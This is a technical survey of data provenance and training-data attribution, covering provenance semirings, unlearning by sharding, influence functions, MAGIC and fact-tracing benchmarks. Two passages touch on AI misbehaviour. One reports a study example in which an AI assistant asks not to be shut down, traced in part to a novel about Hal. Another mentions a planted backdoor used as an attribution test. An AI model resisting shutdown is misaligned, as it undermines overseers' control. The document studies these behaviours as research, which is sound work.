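Joins and unions copy values from the input, but a sum creates a new value that changes when a row is removed. Suppose a table has three rows, labelled e₁, e₂ and e₃, for employees with salaries of 20, 10 and 15, and a query returns the total salary. The total is 45 with all three rows and 30 without the third. If the database could label only rows, it would have to list every total that could arise (45, 35, 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10) and label each one with the selection of employees that produces it. With 40 employees, the result could have over a trillion rows.

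Polynomials could not label those rows anyway, because the total 30 appears only when e₃ is absent, and expressions built only from addition and multiplication are monotone. In *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen use this argument to prove that no way of labelling whole rows with elements of a semiring can handle sums or maxima and still let users substitute values for the labels afterwards.

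Their solution is to attach each label to a value inside the sum:

e₁⊗20 + e₂⊗10 + e₃⊗15.

The symbol ⊗ pairs a label with a number. It distributes over addition on both sides, so (a + b)⊗20 = a⊗20 + b⊗20 and a⊗(20 + 10) = a⊗20 + a⊗10, and a pair whose label is 0 equals 0. The expression has only one term per row. Setting e₃ to 0 and the other labels to 1 gives 30. If the table held two copies of the first row, three of the second and one of the third, the same expression would give 2 × 20 + 3 × 10 + 15 = 85.

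For sums, the labels must record how many times a value occurs. With "true" as the label, true⊗20 + true⊗20 would equal true⊗40. It would also equal (true or true)⊗20, which is true⊗20, so the rules would make 40 equal to 20. Maxima don't have this problem, because the larger of 20 and 20 is still 20.

A later part of the query may compare totals, for example to keep only departments whose total is 45. Nobody can tell whether this condition holds until the labels have values, so Amsterdamer and co-workers turn the whole condition, [e₁⊗20 + e₂⊗10 + e₃⊗15 = 1⊗45], into a new label that can appear in further expressions.

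### Two steps of gradient descent

Most models learn by gradient descent. A loss function measures the model's error on each example, and its gradient gives the direction in which changing the weights would increase the loss fastest. Each step moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. The gradient of the total loss is the sum of the gradients for the individual examples, so for the first step the labels work as they do for salaries. Later steps are harder because their gradients depend on weights that already carry labels.

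Take a model with a single weight θ, which is its estimate of how many offices Orrin Labs has. Suppose the registry entry r gives the number as 1 and the press report p gives it as 3. The loss on an example with value x is ½(θ − x)², so its gradient is θ − x. Let the labels r and p be numbers that multiply the two examples' losses, 1 for an example that is present and 0 for one that is absent, and define

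S = 1·r + 3·p and W = r + p.

The total gradient is then Wθ − S. Starting from θ = 0 with step size η, two steps give

θ₁ = 0 − η(W·0 − S) = ηS,

θ₂ = θ₁ − η(Wθ₁ − S) = 2ηS − η²WS.

Let η be 0.25. With both examples present, S = 4 and W = 2, so θ₂ = 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Without the press report, S and W are both 1, and θ₂ = 0.5 − 0.0625 = 0.4375. The formula gives exactly what retraining would give, so this training run has something like how-provenance. Multiplied out, it is

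θ₂ = 0.5r + 1.5p − 0.0625r² − 0.25rp − 0.1875p².

The terms here are amounts that add up to 1.5, and some are negative, whereas each term in the query's *fr + fp* was a separate way to obtain Tromsø. The term −0.25rp arises because each example has moved θ by the second step, which changes the other's gradient. Deleting p alone lowers θ₂ by 1.0625 and deleting r alone lowers it by 0.1875, for a total of 1.25, but deleting both lowers it by 1.5.

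The expression also grows, because each step multiplies it by W. With 1,000 examples, ten steps would produce about 3 × 10²³ terms. Writing θ₂ in terms of θ₁, θ₃ in terms of θ₂ and so on keeps the expression short, but the result is just a list of the training steps, and evaluating it after a deletion amounts to training again.

Most losses do not give a polynomial. The squared loss does because its gradient is linear in θ, so every step only adds and multiplies. Language models use a loss with exponentials and logarithms, and other nonlinear functions between their layers. After two steps, the labels would be inside exponentials, for which the semiring has no rule.

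Lineage is still defined but nearly useless, because every example contributes to the gradient and the lineage of each weight is therefore the whole training set. A witness can be smaller than the training set if the output is coarse. Suppose the model outputs "more than one office" whenever θ₂ is above 1. Then {p} is a witness, since training on p alone gives θ₂ = 1.3125. For the output "at most one office", {r} is a witness but {r, p} is not, so training is not monotone.

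### Updating a regression after a deletion

Linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each feature of an item by a weight and adding the results. With a squared loss, its training uses only addition and multiplication. *PrIU* (Wu, Tannen and Davidson, 2020) uses this property to update a trained regression when someone deletes training examples. It builds on earlier work that extended source labels to matrices, in which the product of two labelled matrices carries the product of their labels. An example's features enter the gradient twice, once in the prediction and once in the correction to the weights, so its label appears squared.

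They found that these expressions need not settle down even when training does. The office example shows why. After T steps the coefficient of the plain term r is 0.25T, which grows without limit, while θ itself approaches 2, the average of the two values. Ever larger terms of opposite sign cancel each other. Wu and colleagues prove that the expressions do converge, on average over the random choice of examples at each step, if multiplying a label by itself leaves it unchanged. With r² = r and p² = p, θ₂ becomes

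0.4375r + 1.3125p − 0.25rp,

and with more steps the three coefficients approach 1, 3 and −2. This rule discards how often training used an example, but that information makes no difference to deletion, since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1.

PrIU saves sums during the original training instead of writing out the polynomial. For each batch of examples, it saves the sums that correspond to S and W. To delete the press report, it would subtract 3 from S and 1 from W and repeat the steps with the new sums. It reads only the deleted examples, which saves the most time when batches are large, features are few and deletions are rare.

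The gradient of logistic regression, which predicts categories, contains an S-shaped curve. PrIU replaces the curve with a million short straight segments and, for each example at each step, reuses the segment the example fell on in the original training. A deletion changes the weights and might move an example onto a different segment, so the update is approximate. The error shrinks as the deleted share of the data gets smaller.

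When less than 1% of the examples were deleted, an optimised version of PrIU was up to about 100 times faster than retraining for linear regression and up to 23 times faster for logistic regression. It was 2.6 times faster on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with 3,072 features each, and 10% faster on text data with 47,236 mostly empty features. These times exclude collecting the sums during the original training. For CIFAR-10, saving the sums also raised memory use to about 34 times that of ordinary training.

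The updated models were exactly as accurate as retrained ones in every test, even with 20% of the examples deleted. Equal accuracy is weak evidence of a match on the particle-physics dataset, where both models chose correctly between two classes only 52.99% of the time, close to chance. The weights are better evidence, because PrIU's scored between 0.979 and 1 for similarity to the retrained ones, where 1 means that both sets point in the same direction. Wu and colleagues also adapted an influence function, which estimates the effect of a deletion from a derivative, to remove many examples at once. This method was sometimes ten times faster than PrIU, but on heartbeat recordings its similarity was only 0.143, and its accuracy was 74.34% compared with 82.78% for retraining. The test was severe for a method designed around small changes, because it deleted a fifth of the data, all of it deliberately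 corrupted.

Wu and colleagues hoped their approach would lead to similar methods for deep neural networks. But the layers of such a network multiply one another's weights and apply a nonlinear function each time, so the saved sums would no longer separate the examples from the weights.

### Nearest neighbours and the steps before training

A nearest-neighbour classifier avoids the problem because it has no weights to train. It stores the examples and gives a new item the category of the most similar one, or the majority category among the K most similar. Suppose three stored emails, in order of similarity to a new one, are a (spam), b (not spam) and d (spam). If K is 1, the classifier calls the new email spam with the provenance

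*a + āb̄d*,

where a bar again means absence. Deleting a changes the answer to "not spam", and deleting b as well changes it back. The expression is exact for every selection, and it has the same form as the label of a document that reaches a model through a top-k search.

Karlaš, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over End-to-End Machine Learning Pipelines*, combined this property with the provenance of the steps that come before training. The rows a model trains on are rarely the rows somebody collected. A program first joins tables, filters them and converts the results to numbers. Except for some of the conversions, these are mostly positive relational operations, so the semiring rules give each training row a label in terms of the raw data:

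- If the program converts each raw row separately, the training row keeps the label a.
- If the program makes several variants of a picture, such as rotated copies, every variant has the label a.
- If the program joins an email to a record about its sender, the training row has the label *as*. Deleting the sender's record therefore removes all the emails joined to it.

DataScope uses these labels to compute the Shapley value of each raw row for a measure such as accuracy. This is intractable for models in general. For a classifier that uses only the nearest neighbour, it takes time proportional to N log N when each of the N rows is converted separately. With joins and K neighbours, it can take time proportional to N⁴, which is polynomial but slow.

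Many real pipelines do not fit this pattern. Scaling a column by its average, for example, makes every training row depend on every raw row. DataScope computes the average once from all the data and holds it constant. It also replaces the user's model with a nearest-neighbour classifier. Its Shapley values are therefore exact for this simplified pipeline but only approximate for the user's own. Karlaš and colleagues examined about 500,000 pipelines from Microsoft users and found that the vast majority either fit the pattern already or did so once such statistics were held constant.

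To test the scores, they randomly flipped labels in training sets of 1,000 examples and then corrected the examples in order of score, starting with the lowest. Accuracy recovered about as fast as with Shapley values estimated by repeated retraining, and sometimes faster. DataScope took a hundredth to a thousandth of the time for logistic regression, and as little as a ten-thousandth for XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. The experiment shows that the scores are good at finding wrong labels, but it did not measure how well they predict how the user's model would behave if trained without a given row.

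Exact provenance is probably most useful to language model developers during data preparation. They split documents into pieces, filter them and merge duplicates, and much of this resembles a query. Suppose a newspaper had copied the registry's sentence about Orrin Labs word for word. Merging the duplicates would leave one training item with the label *r + p*. If the developer deletes *r* from the raw collection and prepares the data again, the sentence stays because the newspaper's copy, *p*, is still there. Deleting the merged item would remove the sentence. A developer who had kept only the prepared data, with the registry recorded as the source, could not distinguish the two cases. Filters that depend on statistics of the whole collection cause the same difficulty as averages.

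### Retraining one part of a model

Another approach is to change the training procedure so that each example can affect only part of the model. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) did this in *Machine Unlearning* to make it feasible to honour requests to delete personal data. Because training is partly random, they define exact deletion by comparing distributions of models. A procedure deletes an example exactly if training with the example and then deleting it gives the same distribution of models as training without it from the start. Methods that leave even a small trace of the example don't meet this definition.

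Their procedure has four parts:

1. Divide the training data into shards, with each example in only one.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, with no exchange of information between the models.
3. Within a shard, add the data in slices and save the weights before each new slice.
4. Answer a question by letting the models vote.

Deleting an example means going back to the last weights saved before the model saw the slice containing it, and retraining that one model from there. With S shards, a single deletion takes on average 1/S of the work of full retraining. Slicing speeds this up further, most of all when the example is in the last slice, where the speedup is a factor of (R + 1)/2 for R slices. If every slice gets the same number of passes, retraining takes on average about two thirds as long as it would without saved weights.

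With 20 shards of 50 slices each, handling eight deletions from a set of shopping records was 4.63 times faster than retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of house-number pictures was 2.45 times faster. The gains are far below 20 because the requests usually affect several shards, with eight random requests falling into six or seven on average. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops helping once there are about three times as many requests as shards.

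In those two tests, accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a harder collection of pictures in 1,000 categories, handling 39 deletions was only 1.36 times faster than retraining, and the share of pictures with the right category among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the drop to about 2 points, but the guarantee then doesn't cover that other data.

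Sharding also makes it easy to find how an answer would change if a whole shard were deleted, because one can leave that shard's model out of the vote without any retraining. With 20 shards, there are about a million possible selections, and a computer can find the answer for each by recounting the same 20 votes. If each publisher's work had its own shard, a deletion test for a publisher would be exact and take almost no computation. The lineage of an answer would still include every shard whose model voted.

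Such a model could lose the answer in the example of Lind's company. If f and r are in different shards, no single model is trained on both the fact that Lind founded Orrin Labs and the fact that the company is in Tromsø. If f, r and p are all in one shard, one model may learn the answer, but the other 19 can outvote it. Facts that appear in only a few documents would be the most likely to be lost, and those are often the facts whose source a reader most wants to find.

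*Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) applies sharding to models that estimate the results of count and sum queries. The method adds the estimates from all the shards instead of taking a majority vote, which makes no sense for such numbers. The result has the same form as the labelled sum of salaries, and a deletion changes only one of its terms. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) extends sharded training to the removal of an entire class of examples. The gain depends on how developers divide the data, because if they assigned examples to shards at random, nearly every shard would contain the class and nearly every model would need retraining.

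### Joining exact records to estimates

Some systems, such as Rain, which handles queries that run on a model's predictions, track the database steps exactly but estimate the effect of training. Karlaš and colleagues describe work of this kind as combining influence functions with data provenance. Suppose a model marks which of 3,500 police cases involved force, and a query counts the marked cases. The provenance of the count is the list of marked cases. If the count looks too high, an influence function can estimate how much each training example affected those marks, which helps find the examples responsible.

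*Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) combines exact provenance records with estimates of influence, starting where the training data enters. Training already calculates gradients that contain each example's contribution, and normally discards them. Traceprop compresses each example's gradient and stores it with a record of the file and rows that the example came from. To explain an output, it compares the stored gradients with the gradient for that output, after correcting for the curvature of the loss. It might find, for example, that row 4,821 of a file of credit records has an influence score of 0.9. The row number comes from an exact record, but the score is an estimate that nobody has checked by retraining without the row.

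Collecting this information during training added 2.6% to the time to fine-tune a model with one billion parameters, compared with 10.7% for the best configuration of LogIX, an existing tool. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the figures were 11.3% and 27.0%. The records cover only the fine-tuning data, so they cannot be used to trace anything the model learned earlier.

Nautiyal could test the quality of the scores only on a much smaller model, because the test requires training the model hundreds of times on random subsets of the data. The test measures how well the outputs predicted from the scores correlate with the retrained models' actual outputs. For a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) trained from scratch, the correlation was 0.641 for Traceprop, 0.639 for LogIX and about 0 for random scores. When Nautiyal fine-tuned a pretrained model with 160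 million parameters to classify film reviews, no method achieved a correlation above about 0.07, probably because the model could already do much of the task and depended very little on any single review.

Two other tests also went badly. Nautiyal planted wrong labels in the training data and ranked the examples by how strongly each one influenced the model's loss on that same example. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.795, the same as ranking examples by the size of their gradients. The scores had to match, because comparing a gradient with itself gives the square of its size. A version with a correction similar to Traceprop's scored slightly lower, at 0.781. In the second test, Nautiyal planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave, and looked for the examples that had taught it. Simply comparing the model's hidden states worked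 better than any of the gradient methods.

The records also allow scores to be grouped by source, which is closer to what an auditor or a publisher might want. Nautiyal tested whether the grouped scores identified the most relevant source table for a prediction. They did so more often than a simple baseline on three of four financial and criminal-justice datasets, including one of 1.3 million loans (67.0% compared with 61.9%). They did not beat the baseline on the fourth, a single bank survey that Nautiyal had divided into "sources" afterwards.

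Traceprop can select examples for deletion by their source, such as all the rows from one file, and adjust the weights to raise the model's loss on them. In one case the loss on the chosen examples rose from 3.23 to 4.79, while accuracy on other data stayed at about 84%. The higher loss shows that the model fits those examples less well, but a model trained without them might have had a different loss and different weights. Traceprop labels such deletions as approximate in its reports, and Nautiyal advises anyone with a strict duty to erase data to also use a method such as sharded training.

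## Influence functions and where they depart from provenance

Traceprop's scores belong to a large family of estimates that use a derivative instead of retraining the model. This derivative, called the influence function, is the rate at which the model would change if training gave one document slightly more weight. Statisticians used it in the 1970s to study how much a single observation can change an estimate, and Koh and Liang introduced it to deep learning in 2017.

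### The derivative with respect to one example's weight

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, begin with weights θ\* that minimise the average loss over N training examples:

J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ).

Add a small multiple ε of the loss on one example z. The best weights now depend on ε, and the gradient is zero at the new minimum:

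∇J(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives H(dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ\*) = 0, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. So

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ\*).

Usually the interest is in some output m(θ), such as the model's loss on "Orrin Labs is based in Tromsø". By the chain rule, the influence of z on m is

dm/dε = −∇m(θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ\*).

The factor −∇L(z, θ\*) is the direction in which z pushes the weights. The inverse Hessian converts this push into a change in the weights, which is large in directions where the total loss curves gently and small where it curves sharply. The factor ∇m measures how much that change affects the output. Deleting z corresponds to ε = −1/N, which removes z's term from the average, so the predicted effect is −1/N times the influence.

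A model with one weight θ, trained with the loss ½(θ − x)² on the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, learns their mean, 4. The gradient for an example x is then 4 − x and the Hessian is 1, so the influence of x on θ is x − 4 and the predicted effect of deleting x is −(x − 4)/5.

| Deleted | New mean | Actual change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 and 10 | 2 | −2 | −1.2 |

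The predictions are too small because deleting a number gives each remaining one more weight in the mean. Deleting k of n numbers changes the mean by n/(n − k) times the prediction. The error hardly matters when deleting one document in a billion, but deleting half the data produces a change twice as large as predicted.

The number 4 has zero influence because it equals the mean. It is still in the lineage because the sum uses every number. The set {4} is also a witness by itself, since a dataset containing only 4 has the same mean. An item can therefore have zero influence even though the computation used it.

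### The same calculation on a provenance polynomial

Provenance polynomials also have derivatives. The polynomial for Tromsø, P = *fr + fp*, counts the derivations of the answer and equals 2 when every label is 1. At that point, its derivative is *r + p* = 2 with respect to f, and *f* = 1 with respect to each of r and p. Subtracting each derivative from 2 predicts exactly how many derivations remain, which is 0 without f and 1 without r or without p.

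When f and r are both deleted, the prediction is 2 − 2 − 1 = −1 derivations, but the true number is 0. Both derivatives include the loss of the term *fr*, so it is subtracted twice. The prediction is also wrong for a single deletion if the deleted label is squared. The earlier example 2s² + rs equals 3 when both labels are 1, and its derivative for s is 5, so the prediction for deleting s is 3 − 5 = −2 copies of a row.

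To find out only whether Tromsø appears, one differentiates *f(r + p − rp)*. With every label at 1, the derivatives with respect to *f*, *r* and *p* are 1, 0 and 0, the same scores as deleting one item at a time. So an influence function is roughly a smoothed version of the one-at-a-time deletion test, with the same weakness when sources can replace one another.

### What the estimates approximate in a neural network

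The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum, but neural networks typically have many equally good sets of weights, and developers often stop training early. The Hessian may then have no inverse, so practical methods add a damping constant λ that makes it invertible. They also approximate the Hessian, because it has 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights.

By 2022 several groups had found that the resulting estimates matched retraining poorly. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to five differences between the estimate and retraining:

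1. The warm-start gap. Retraining begins from random weights, whereas the derivative describes a small move away from the trained weights.
2. The proximity gap. Damping has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the trained weights.
3. The non-convergence gap. If training stopped early, some of the change after retraining comes from extra training rather than from the deletion.
4. Linearisation error, from replacing a curve with its tangent.
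5. Solver error, from computing the inverse Hessian only roughly.

The first three accounted for most of the mismatch in every kind of neural network tested. For most networks, the last two were at least ten times smaller. In a small transformer language model, the non-convergence gap was the largest.

The example of the mean shows how that gap arises. Suppose training stops when θ has reached 3 on its way to 4. Deleting the number 10 and then training to the end takes θ to 2.5, a change of −0.5. This total is a poor measure of the effect of the number 10, because it combines −1.5 from the deletion with +1 that further training would have added anyway.

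Bae and colleagues therefore defined another target, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the set of weights that minimises

(1/N) Σ D(new prediction, old prediction) − εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²,

where θˢ are the trained weights, finished or not, and ε = 1/N for a deletion. The Bregman divergence D measures how far a prediction has moved, and for the squared loss it is half the squared difference. The first term thus keeps the model's predictions on the training data as they were, the second makes the model worse on z, and the third keeps the weights nearby. In the example stopped at 3, with no damping, the PBRF moves θ to 1.25, a change of −1.75. The influence function predicts −1.4, which is much closer to this than to −0.5.

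For five networks trained on handwritten digits, they compared influence estimates of the change in test loss with three ways of carrying out the deletion. These are the correlations:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
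| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Each correlation comes from only 20 deletions, so a value between about −0.44 and 0.44 could easily be due to chance. The last column is clear enough to show that the estimates are fairly accurate for a model that loses the effect of one example but otherwise stays the same, though not for a model trained without that example.

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters and checked their estimates against the PBRF. They did not test how well the PBRF captures the training they wanted to understand, and they expect it to miss large reorganisations inside a model. In one example, an AI assistant asks not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the highest-scoring training passages only shared words with the response, such as "continue" and "existing".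 For the largest model, the top passage came from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with a human crew to stay. The match is suggestive, but nobody retrained the model without the novel to check whether it affected the response.

### One model or the average of many

The randomness of training also affects influence scores. *f-INE* (2025) shows that scores from influence functions and two related methods, TRAK and TracIn, vary when the training data is shuffled. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) propose predicting how the training data affects the whole distribution of outputs across training runs. A training example can change that distribution drastically without changing its average. The paper also shows, without assuming a bowl-shaped loss, that influence functions arise as a limit of differentiating through training. This better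 justifies using the formula for neural networks, but the formula then describes a population of models.

Provenance is about one run. Suppose 90 of 100 training runs that include the press report p produce a model that answers "Tromsø", and 60 of 100 do so without p. The average effect of p is 30 percentage points, but a user whose model answers "Tromsø" still doesn't know whether that model would have given the same answer if trained without p.

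Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, write the expected squared error of any prediction as

(prediction − average outcome)² + variance of the outcome.

No method that uses only the data can reduce the second part. Single-model attribution avoids it by fixing the starting weights, the order of the data and every other source of randomness. The output then depends only on which examples are present, like the function F for a database query.

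### Differentiating through the whole training run

MAGIC computes the influence function of that fixed run exactly. It works backwards from the output, applies the chain rule at every training step, and adds up the effects of each example's weight on the result. It does not require training to have reached a minimum of the loss, and it does not need the Hessian of the final loss.

"Exactly" refers to the derivative. In the previous section, two steps of training on the registry's figure r and the press's figure p gave

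θ₂ = 0.5r + 1.5p − 0.0625r² − 0.25rp − 0.1875p².

With both labels at 1, the derivatives are 0.125 for r and 0.875 for p. They predict a change of −0.875 from deleting p, but the actual change is −1.0625. For deleting both r and p, they predict a change of −1, but the actual change is −1.5.

When the training set is large and few examples are removed, the linear approximation can be very accurate. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data, retrained with the same randomness, and compared the losses with MAGIC's predictions. The correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions. Existing methods reached about 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than guessing on Gemma. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, while the older methods' predictions had the wrong order of magnitude.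 MAGIC's accuracy fell as the share of removed data rose towards 20%.

MAGIC fixes two of the problems above. It differentiates the actual training run rather than a substitute objective, and it describes one model. Its result is still a derivative with one score per training example, and the output it traces is a loss.

It also requires the final output to depend smoothly on the examples' weights, which many standard training procedures do not guarantee. One workaround is to treat the model's weights after a few hundred training steps as the starting point, but then the method can't account for data the model saw earlier. The larger obstacle is computation, since explaining a single output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

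Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation needed to explain many outputs. Differentiation is linear, so one backward pass can measure any weighted mixture of outputs. They choose a limited number of mixtures and estimate the individual scores from the results, with one extra forward pass for each. Their MAGE method chooses mixtures that recover the scores as accurately as possible, and SPELL chooses mixtures that predict the results of retraining.

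They tested both on 500 outputs with 50 backward passes, a tenth of what MAGIC needs. When they removed 1% of the data, SPELL's predictions had an average correlation with retraining of 0.34 for an image classifier and 0.39 for a small language model. With 100 passes, the correlations rose to 0.45 and 0.55. MAGIC's full calculation reached 0.91 and 0.995. SPELL is more accurate than other ways of using the same number of passes, but much less accurate than MAGIC.

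With 100 passes on the classifier, MAGE recovered the table of scores with a relative error of only 0.16, but its correlation with retraining was 0.34. A few outputs with very large scores dominate the error, while the correlation counts every output equally, so a method can find the largest influences well and still explain a typical answer poorly.

Some methods that need less computation also follow the training run but simplify its steps. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that these methods usually assume plain gradient descent, although developers train most modern models with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients. They tested the estimates by leaving an example out of a single training step and repeating the rest. Accounting for AdamW raised the correlation between the estimates and the test results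 from 0.37 to 0.73 for GPT-2 at the highest learning rate they tried, and from 0.33 to 0.67 for Llama 3.2-1B at the lowest. Accuracy depended heavily on the learning rate. For a small image network, the corrected method's correlation was only 0.09 at a high rate, but 0.79 at a rate a hundred times lower. Larger steps make the tangent approximation less accurate, and the errors accumulate over the rest of the run.

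### Sets of documents that random deletions miss

In the example of the mean, the predictions would get a perfect score in a test on random subsets of a fixed size. The true change is always the same multiple of the predicted change, so their correlation is 1 even when each prediction is 40% too small, as it is for deleting 4 and 10.

Random subsets also rarely contain the combinations that matter for provenance. A random 1% of the data includes both r and p about once in 10,000 draws. Chen and colleagues used 300 subsets at each removal rate, which would give about a 3% chance of testing that pair. If a model keeps the answer "Tromsø" until both documents are gone, a method could predict the effect of random deletions almost perfectly without showing that either document is enough to sustain the answer. Detecting this requires deleting the two together or scoring them as a pair, and a collection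 of a million documents has half a trillion pairs.

### Keyword search against influence scores

An influence score for a language model normally concerns the loss on a particular string of words, which depends on the fact the words state but also on their phrasing, their format and how common the answer is. Grosse and colleagues found that a training passage had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. When they reversed the order, the influence fell to almost nothing. "Tromsø is home to Orrin Labs" might therefore score near zero for completing "Orrin Labs is based in", although it states the same fact. That score may be accurate, because the model might not learn to complete one sentence from the other, but a reader looking for a source would still want to see the Tromsø sentence.

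Fact tracing tests this directly by having a method find the training texts that state a fact. The usual baseline is BM25, a keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. It does not use the model. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) tuned several attribution methods, choosing the best layers and checkpoints, but all of them still did worse than BM25 on the FTRACE-TREX benchmark. The attribution methods were considerably more competitive on a synthetic set where the wording varied more.

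*FASTTRACK* (2024) examined failures of both BM25 and TracIn. BM25 can return a text that contradicts the fact, as long as the words match, and it was much less accurate on paraphrased queries. TracIn, which compares gradients, tended to return sentences with the same missing word and depended on questions and answers having the same form.

Better gradient methods still often miss the texts that support a fact. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) compared BM25 and a search based on meaning with two gradient methods, TRAK and its own TrackStar. BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding texts that entail a given fact. In models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, Ruis and co-workers found a supporting document among the 500 highest-scoring ones in only 30% to 55% of cases.

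Like FakeWiki, these tests score a method on finding text that supports a fact, whether or not the model used that text. BM25's success on them shows that influence scores are a poor way to find a source to cite, but not that BM25 finds what a model used, since it would return the same list for two models trained on different data.

### Redundancy, distractors and the choice of loss

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated why the scores fail. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented knowledge, such as new functions that always return a fixed value, and changed one property of the data at a time. For a fact taught by N documents, they measured the share of those documents that a method ranked in its top N.

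TRAK found about 90% with one document per function, but less than 10% with 50. EK-FAC, the approximation that Grosse and colleagues used, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding documents that copied the form of the question but described another function reduced TRAK's result to zero. BM25 did well throughout, partly because the functions' unusual names made keyword matching easy.

The decline with redundancy may not be an error. A perfect estimate of the effect of deleting a single document would give each of 50 interchangeable documents a score close to zero. The benchmark instead gives credit for finding all 50, which is closer to lineage.

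Yu and colleagues found another cause. A document's gradient averages over all its tokens, and the few that state the fact get lost among the rest. The standard loss makes this worse. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, then

gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log(p/(1 − p)).

Under the first loss, a token that the model predicts with 99% confidence contributes a hundredth of what it would under the second, the negative log-odds. Such tokens are often the ones whose content the model has learned. The paper used the second loss and scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens. In one test with distractors and 50 documents per function, these two changes took the simplest gradient method from finding 1% of the right documents to finding all of them. One change alone gave 30%, and the other 35%. Across six methods and all the datasets, the combination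 added between 35 and 72 percentage points.

This improvement takes the score further from the derivative in the textbook formula, since the model was trained with the first loss. It probably helps because the textbook formula uses gradients from the end of training. The model may have learned the fact from a token much earlier, when that token's gradient was large, even if it now predicts the token confidently. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) argues more generally that influence functions use only the final model, and so cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning.

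Changing the loss also improved the rankings in a causal test on FTRACE-TREX, in which Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. When they removed the most documents, accuracy on the facts fell by 40% with TRAK's new ranking and 8% with its old one. With EK-FAC, it fell by 46% with the new ranking and 30% with the old one. Keeping only the top ten tokens made little difference on FTRACE-TREX, so that step may help only on the invented data.

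### Removing a property and training again

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, first made sure the model had learned from the texts they were looking for. They chose a property, removed every training sentence they could find that had it, and trained one model on the full data and another on the filtered data. They kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. For those questions, the removed sentences must have mattered as a group, so an influence method should find them.

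The models used the GPT-2 architecture and trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. Four of the properties were grammatical. One was that words such as "anymore" normally need a negation, as in "I'm not playing anymore". Given pairs of correct and incorrect sentences testing this property, the model trained on the full 5.6 billion tokens preferred the correct one 86% of the time. After filtering, this dropped to 54%, close to chance. Filtering had a similar effect on two of the other properties, but little effect on the choice between "There are few cars" and "There are all cars", perhaps because the filter missed some examples.

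Facts were much harder to remove. The researchers took facts that link two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, and kept those whose entities appeared together at least ten times. They deleted every sentence containing both entities, and sentences containing only one unless that entity was too common. The full models had learned about 113 of the 601 eligible facts in a general collection of texts, and about 660 of 3,221 in Wikipedia. The filtered models lacked only 52 and 261 of these, so more than half of the learned facts survived the removal of their obvious sources.

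The filter probably missed some sentences that used other names, and a model can sometimes guess a fact from related ones. Removing text even helped in some cases. For example, with Warsaw gone as a competing answer, the model could answer "Prague" for the Czech Republic.

To score a sentence, they subtracted its influence on the wrong answer from its influence on the right one. On average, the removed sentences scored higher than the others in the large majority of tests. The table shows how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the property, for the best of three influence methods on the models with the most data:

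| Property | Influence | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | up to 86% | lower |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | up to 51% | about equal |
| "Anymore" and similar words | up to 51% | lower |
| "The boy hurt himself" | up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts, general collection | up to 35% | lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | up to 26% | lower |

Even 26% is far above chance. If 100 of five million sentences contain both of a fact's entities, ten random sentences will include one of those 100 about once in 5,000 tries. BM25's low scores for facts are partly due to the subtraction, which leaves little except the name of the answer. BM25 improved substantially when the researchers ranked sentences by the right answer alone. Ranking by a single answer is also more realistic, because a user tracing an output seldom has a matching wrong answer or knows which answer is right. But for two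 of the grammatical properties, influence scores didn't work well without the subtraction.

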